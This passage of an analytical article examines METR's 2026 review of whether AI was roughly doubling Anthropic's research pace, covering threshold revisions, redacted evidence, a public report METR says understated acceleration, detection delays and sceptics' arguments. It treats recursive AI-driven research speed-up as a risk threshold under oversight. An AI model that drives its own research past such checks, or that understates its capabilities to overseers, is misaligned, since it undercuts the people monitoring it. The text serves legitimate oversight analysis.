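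Each change also had a reasonable justification. Nobody could measure the sixfold margin. Productivity can rise several times over without doubling the pace of progress, so the productivity reading would have triggered the threshold well before the acceleration Anthropic wanted to catch. The July change deals with a real ambiguity, because AI that only keeps the pace steady is weak evidence of a runaway loop. Keeping a badly defined threshold would not have made anyone safer, and Anthropic admits that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

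Outsiders cannot tell a sound correction from a convenient one when a company changes a threshold as a model nears it. Anthropic publishes its changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Neither step prevents a late revision. A company could reduce suspicion by applying a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

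## The acceleration at Anthropic and when it was noticed

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its acceleration threshold. If the pace doubled in October 2025, the declaration came 13 months later, but METR's evidence is also consistent with the threshold having been crossed in mid-2026, or not yet.

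### What METR could see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the investigation for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic was therefore expecting further acceleration, though not necessarily a doubling, months before it declared one.

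This review differed from earlier ones mainly because METR had access to models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to its executive summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. The forecasts matter because Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects.

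METR initially thought a marked speed-up would be surprising. Research gets harder over time and progress depends partly on training compute, so other inputs would have had to grow a great deal to produce one. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the project's staff came to think the pace had roughly doubled, but they still disagreed among themselves.

### The size of the speed-up

METR's slope ratio of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from Anthropic's AECI scores. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's description of this result, that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

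The interval lies well above 1, so random scatter is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But the interval reflects only the scatter under one method of analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall estimate therefore has a wider range. It thinks the pace has probably doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

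The ratio of 1.9 is also an average over the year. If the pace jumped in October 2025 and stayed there, it is now 1.9 times the old rate. If it climbed steadily from the old rate, it had reached 2.8 times that rate by October 2026. METR can't tell these cases apart with much confidence, but it lists evidence that some growth rates have risen further as one reason its estimate may be too low.

The baseline is just as important. METR compared the last year with March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledges reasons why Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow in that earlier period. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first explanation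 is right, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth, and Anthropic's normal pace would only have to be about a third higher than METR measured to bring the ratio down from 1.9 to 1.4. If the second is right, competitors' scores are a poor basis for comparison and 1.9 is the better figure.

### What rests on METR's judgment

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is a judgment by people who saw confidential evidence. If it is right, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else added about 0.2 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff it interviewed said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

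Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could publish its general conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important to those conclusions. It could not publish the redacted evidence, and sometimes found it hard even to describe what was missing without revealing it. Its report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

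Outsiders can see the AECI scores in the most detail, but little of the evidence on causes or bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the information is commercially sensitive and that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it applies to the same facts a sceptic would need to assess the speed-up. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. But METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, so it may not all point towards a doubling.

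### What Anthropic told the public during 2026

Anthropic decided in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, and returned to the question in its August Risk Report, which covered the models it had on 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

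Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

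No estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible as a description of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold. METR concluded, in a sentence KSL quotes, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The published figures then rose quickly. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after adding the unreleased models. These estimates rely on different data, and the lowest was only a minimum, so they do not mean that the pace itself rose by a quarter in six weeks.

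Cotra noted that in the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When METR published its findings on 5 November, McCandlish replied that many of them matched his own view, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. The remaining entries in the table come from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, Zinner's account of what the company told investors, and Mathur's report on the delayed model.

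| Date in 2026 | Where | What it stated about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview | Slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3; threshold not crossed |
| August | Public Risk Report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Private Risk Report | Central estimate just below two; more than two is plausible |
| Late September | Card for Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
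| Autumn, before METR's report | Card for Haiku 5.5 | A speed-up of 1.7 |
| First week of November | Share-sale filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's report | Slope ratio 1.9; overall pace probably about double, mostly because of AI |
| 9 November | Card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Statement to investors | Threshold met, given expectations for future models and the overall pace |
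| End of November | Anthropic's announcement | Pre-training of the next frontier model delayed by at least six weeks |

### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold

The day after METR's report appeared, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She read METR's findings as meeting the policy's criteria for both the pace of progress and its cause.

Her argument about the cause is hard to dispute. METR's central guess for AI's share is 80%, well above the "substantial part" that the policy requires, and even half would be hard to call insubstantial.

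Her argument about the pace depends on treating "about twice" as twice. The benchmark scores give 1.9, slightly less than a doubling, and in its broader estimate METR put the odds of at least a doubling at roughly even. METR also limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and was less certain how far the speed-up extends to broader ones, while the threshold concerns aggregate capabilities. Someone who thinks a company must establish a doubling before declaring one could reasonably have written "may imminently meet".

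METR's baseline could make the estimated ratio too high or too low. If Anthropic grew unusually slowly before October 2025, a fairer baseline would put the ratio further below two. But Claude was already writing most of the company's code by late 2025. If that had sped up research during the baseline period, the pace without AI would have been slower than the baseline, and the true ratio would be above 1.9.

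A share-sale filing also warns investors about something that might happen, whereas a determination under the policy brings the policy's commitments into force. The filing's weaker wording committed Anthropic to less, although it stood for only about a week.

Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November concern different things, though they appear to contradict each other. The card for Mythos 5.2 was about one released model, while the statement to investors was about the company's overall pace and the models it expected to build. Anthropic thus declared the threshold met without conceding that any existing model had crossed it. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

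### How late the declaration came

The delay depends on how the pace rose. In the simplest case, the pace doubled at once on 1 October 2025. If it instead climbed steadily and averaged 1.9 times the old pace over the year, it passed double in late April 2026. METR's view of the July models suggests that it had doubled by the middle of July. If the ratio of 1.4 that METR got with all developers' models is the average of a steady climb at Anthropic, the current pace would be 1.8 times the old one and would reach double around 1 January 2027.

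| Case | Date the pace doubled | Published bend of 7 April | Declaration of 10 November | Progress between crossing and declaration, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden doubling | 1 October 2025 | 6 months after | 13 months after | About 27 months |
| Steady climb averaging 1.9 | Late April 2026 | 2 weeks before | 6 to 7 months after | About 17 months |
| Crossing by mid-July | 15 July 2026 | 3 months before | 4 months after | About 8 months |
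| Steady climb averaging 1.4 | About 1 January 2027 | 9 months before | 7 weeks before | None |

A sudden doubling in October 2025 would mean the longest delay, but it fits the policy least well because METR thinks other causes probably contributed a lot at the time. It still helps separate the sources of delay. An ideal detector needs about six months to notice a doubling in data this noisy, and Anthropic published the bend in its scores after six months. The company spent the other seven months looking for the cause and deciding whether it counted.

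If AI's share has to be large as well, the date of the crossing depends on what "substantial" means. Suppose AI's share of the acceleration rose evenly from 20% in October 2025 to 80% a year later. The 80% comes from METR's estimate, but the 20% is a guess. AI would have accounted for a third of the acceleration in late December, half at the beginning of April and two-thirds in the second week of July. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which of these is enough, so the date could vary by more than six months even if everyone agreed on the data.

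In the cases where the threshold was crossed in 2026, it is harder to argue that nobody could have known. By August, Anthropic privately estimated the acceleration at just below two times and thought that more than two was plausible. A company that acted on a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would have declared the threshold met then, about three months before Anthropic did. At double speed, those three months brought as much progress as six months at the old rate.

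In the last case, the declaration came only seven weeks early. Anthropic took seven and a half months to complete one of the safeguards on its roadmap, so a seven-week warning would help mostly by prompting a pause, and Anthropic did delay its next model. If the ratio of 1.4 instead reflects a one-time jump to a steady pace, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold and may not do so until something else changes.

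### Why outsiders saw less

Epoch AI's public index showed little sign of a doubling. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 161.7 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), a rate of 16 or 17 points a year. That was close to the 15.5 points a year Epoch had measured for the period after April 2024. Using data to September 2026, Epoch estimated that reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year over the two years since they first appeared. If every developer had doubled its pace in October 2025, the average over those two years would have been about 20.

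The speed-up that Epoch AI reported in April 2026 was the earlier, industry-wide one that came with reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of that speed-up.

Much of the difference comes from models that the public could not use. These models make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, though Mowshowitz concedes that one can argue this from the public models alone. Anthropic's scores used to rise by about 14 or 15 points a year, so at 1.9 times that pace, a model four months ahead of the public ones would score about nine points higher.

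If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it stayed at four months, outsiders would see an acceleration four months late. A growing delay also makes the acceleration look smaller. Suppose a company's internal models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, while the delay grows from six weeks to four months within a year. The public then sees nine and a half months' worth of the company's progress in 12 months, and measures a speedup of about 1.5 times. Safety checks and restricted releases lengthen the delay, so a company that becomes more careful about releases can make its acceleration harder to see from outside.

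A trend line of industry-wide records also hides some of the change, because a company that speeds up from behind sets no new records until it catches up. If its best model is five points below the leader's and improves by 28 points a year while the leader's improves by 15, it needs about four and a half months to catch up, and the industry-wide line keeps its old slope until then. This may have happened to some extent at Anthropic, since analysts gave catching up with competitors as one explanation for the Mythos Preview jump.

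The two indexes also test different skills. Todd guessed that Epoch's scores at the high end depend more on mathematics and Anthropic's more on coding. If so, a company that uses AI to improve its coding models would see more of the gain in an index like Anthropic's, which would then be a poor measure of general ability. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate scores on its index relative to Epoch's.

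### When the other indicators moved

Growth in the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merges sped up twice. Anthropic dates the first increase to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and the second to 2026, when models began to work by themselves for longer. The first came before or around October 2025, and the second at least three months later. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after it filed to go public.

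Staff-reported productivity rose later, but closer to the dates that matter for the threshold. In April, staff put their uplift with Mythos Preview at about four times. In October, users of the most capable internal model reported about 12 times, which The Indian Express describes as double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, implying about six times in the summer. Reported uplift would therefore have passed Redwood Research's doubling point of 5.3 times between April and the summer, which fits METR's suspicion about the July models.

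Anthropic had said in April that doubling the pace would take an uplift of roughly 40 times, and even the October reports fall far short of that. If the reported 12 times is taken at face value, the labour weight and software share that reproduce Anthropic's figure give a total pace of about 1.55 times normal. Redwood Research's weights give about 2.9 times, before allowing for research getting harder. METR's central estimate lies between the two and its range includes both, so the review doesn't settle which conversion is right. It does make Anthropic's April figure look high, unless staff reported less help than they were getting.

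The polls seem more likely to overstate the speed-up than to understate it. Someone can do all their work 12 times faster only if the part that AI can't accelerate used to take less than a twelfth of their time. If researchers spent a fifth of their time deciding what to try and talking to colleagues, and AI speeds up none of that, they can do the same mix of work at most five times faster. METR heard that people still lead the research, which suggests that these activities matter. METR therefore seems right to distrust the polls, although the rise from four to 12 may be informative even if the individual figures are not.

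Staff reports would still have given the earliest usable warning of a crossing in 2026. The uplift that staff reported reached fourfold in April, seven months before the declaration. But nobody could act on the reports with much confidence, because published conversions from uplift to pace disagreed widely.

### The sceptics' case after METR's review

Analysts who doubted the acceleration in the spring relied partly on explanations that METR has since been able to check. The Forecasting AI Futures post suggested that extra compute might explain the Mythos Preview jump, since leaked information described the model as part of a new tier, larger than the Opus models. The post reported finding no reliable compute estimates. METR had the compute figures for each domain of training and did not think they explained the acceleration. It did not rule out that larger experiments helped, so Tadepalli's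 argument about research compute could still hold.

Ramez Naam's doubts are harder to answer. He converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale, using an earlier Claude model as the link, and outside estimates of this sort put the model roughly on trend. He also argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. METR partly agrees, and names the AECI's focus on checkable tasks as a reason the speed-up may have been overestimated. But METR also sees evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real effects. Outsiders cannot weigh these against each other without the redacted material.

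It is also unclear whether the speed-up will sustain itself. In a July note on METR's website, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models whether AI's effects on research could feed back strongly enough to keep it going. AI can cause a real acceleration even if this feedback is too weak to sustain it.

Staff reports so far offer little support for the view that the feedback loop is weak. Under Redwood Research's weights, uplift has to double about every six months to sustain a doubled pace, and the uplift staff reported tripled between April and October. But these figures come from polls that METR distrusts and cover a single interval at a company whose compute was also growing. According to Mowshowitz, Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index of AI-led work has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that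 year. The extrapolation assumes that the index will keep rising on its current curve, which is based on only a few months of data.

The answer affects whether the threshold was met, because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling only if the automation behind it makes further acceleration likely. If later evidence showed that the feedback loop was weak, Anthropic could argue that the threshold had not been met in November even though the pace had doubled.
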